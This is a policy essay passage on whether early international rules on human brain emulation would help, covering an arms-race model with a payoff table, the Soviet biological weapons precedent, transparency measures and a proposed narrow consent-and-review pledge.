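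The objection is that a rule without inspections restrains only governments that would have been careful anyway. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, warn that fear of falling behind could lead states to give up ethical and legal limits on military neurotechnology. If officials believed that a rival was about to emulate its best scientists, a UNESCO recommendation would not restrain them for long.

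But a rule that restrains only one side can still make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a side with nobody to race against has no reason to cut safety. The results below are for a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Who races | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| both sides | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| only the leader | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| only the follower | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

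A cautious country that is behind does better by staying out of the race, because its rival can then be more careful, so the objection is mostly wrong about followers. It is mostly right about leaders, since a cautious country that is ahead loses a little by staying out, and would lose more if the two countries were bitter enemies.

All of this depends on the rival believing that the other side has stopped. The Soviet biological weapons program continued after the United States had ended its own, and the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk showed that it was careless. An early rule would therefore do more good if it made research visible to outsiders, for example through a public list of large brain-scanning facilities and visits by foreign scientists. Such visits can't prove that a state has no hidden program, but they would be easier to arrange now, while brain-mapping researchers still share their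 data openly.

A rule could also help insiders see through a cover story, such as Biopreparat's claim that its secret work was for defense. A technician who knew her country had promised never to run a human emulation without outside review would find it easier to recognize a violation, and perhaps to decide to report it.

Early rules also have drawbacks. UNIDIR notes that critics of Chile's rules found terms such as "mental integrity" too vague for courts to apply and feared that premature rules would hurt legitimate research. A broad ban on "brain emulation" could likewise hinder work on models that help surgeons treat epilepsy. A treaty might also lead some defense ministry to conclude that emulation was worth having.

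A narrow promise would avoid most of these problems. Governments could agree not to run a human emulation without the donor's informed consent and an independent review, and to hold their armed forces and spy agencies to the same rule. They could leave brain mapping and animal research unrestricted. Governments would give up almost nothing today by making this promise, and if one refused, the others would have a reason to start watching it.
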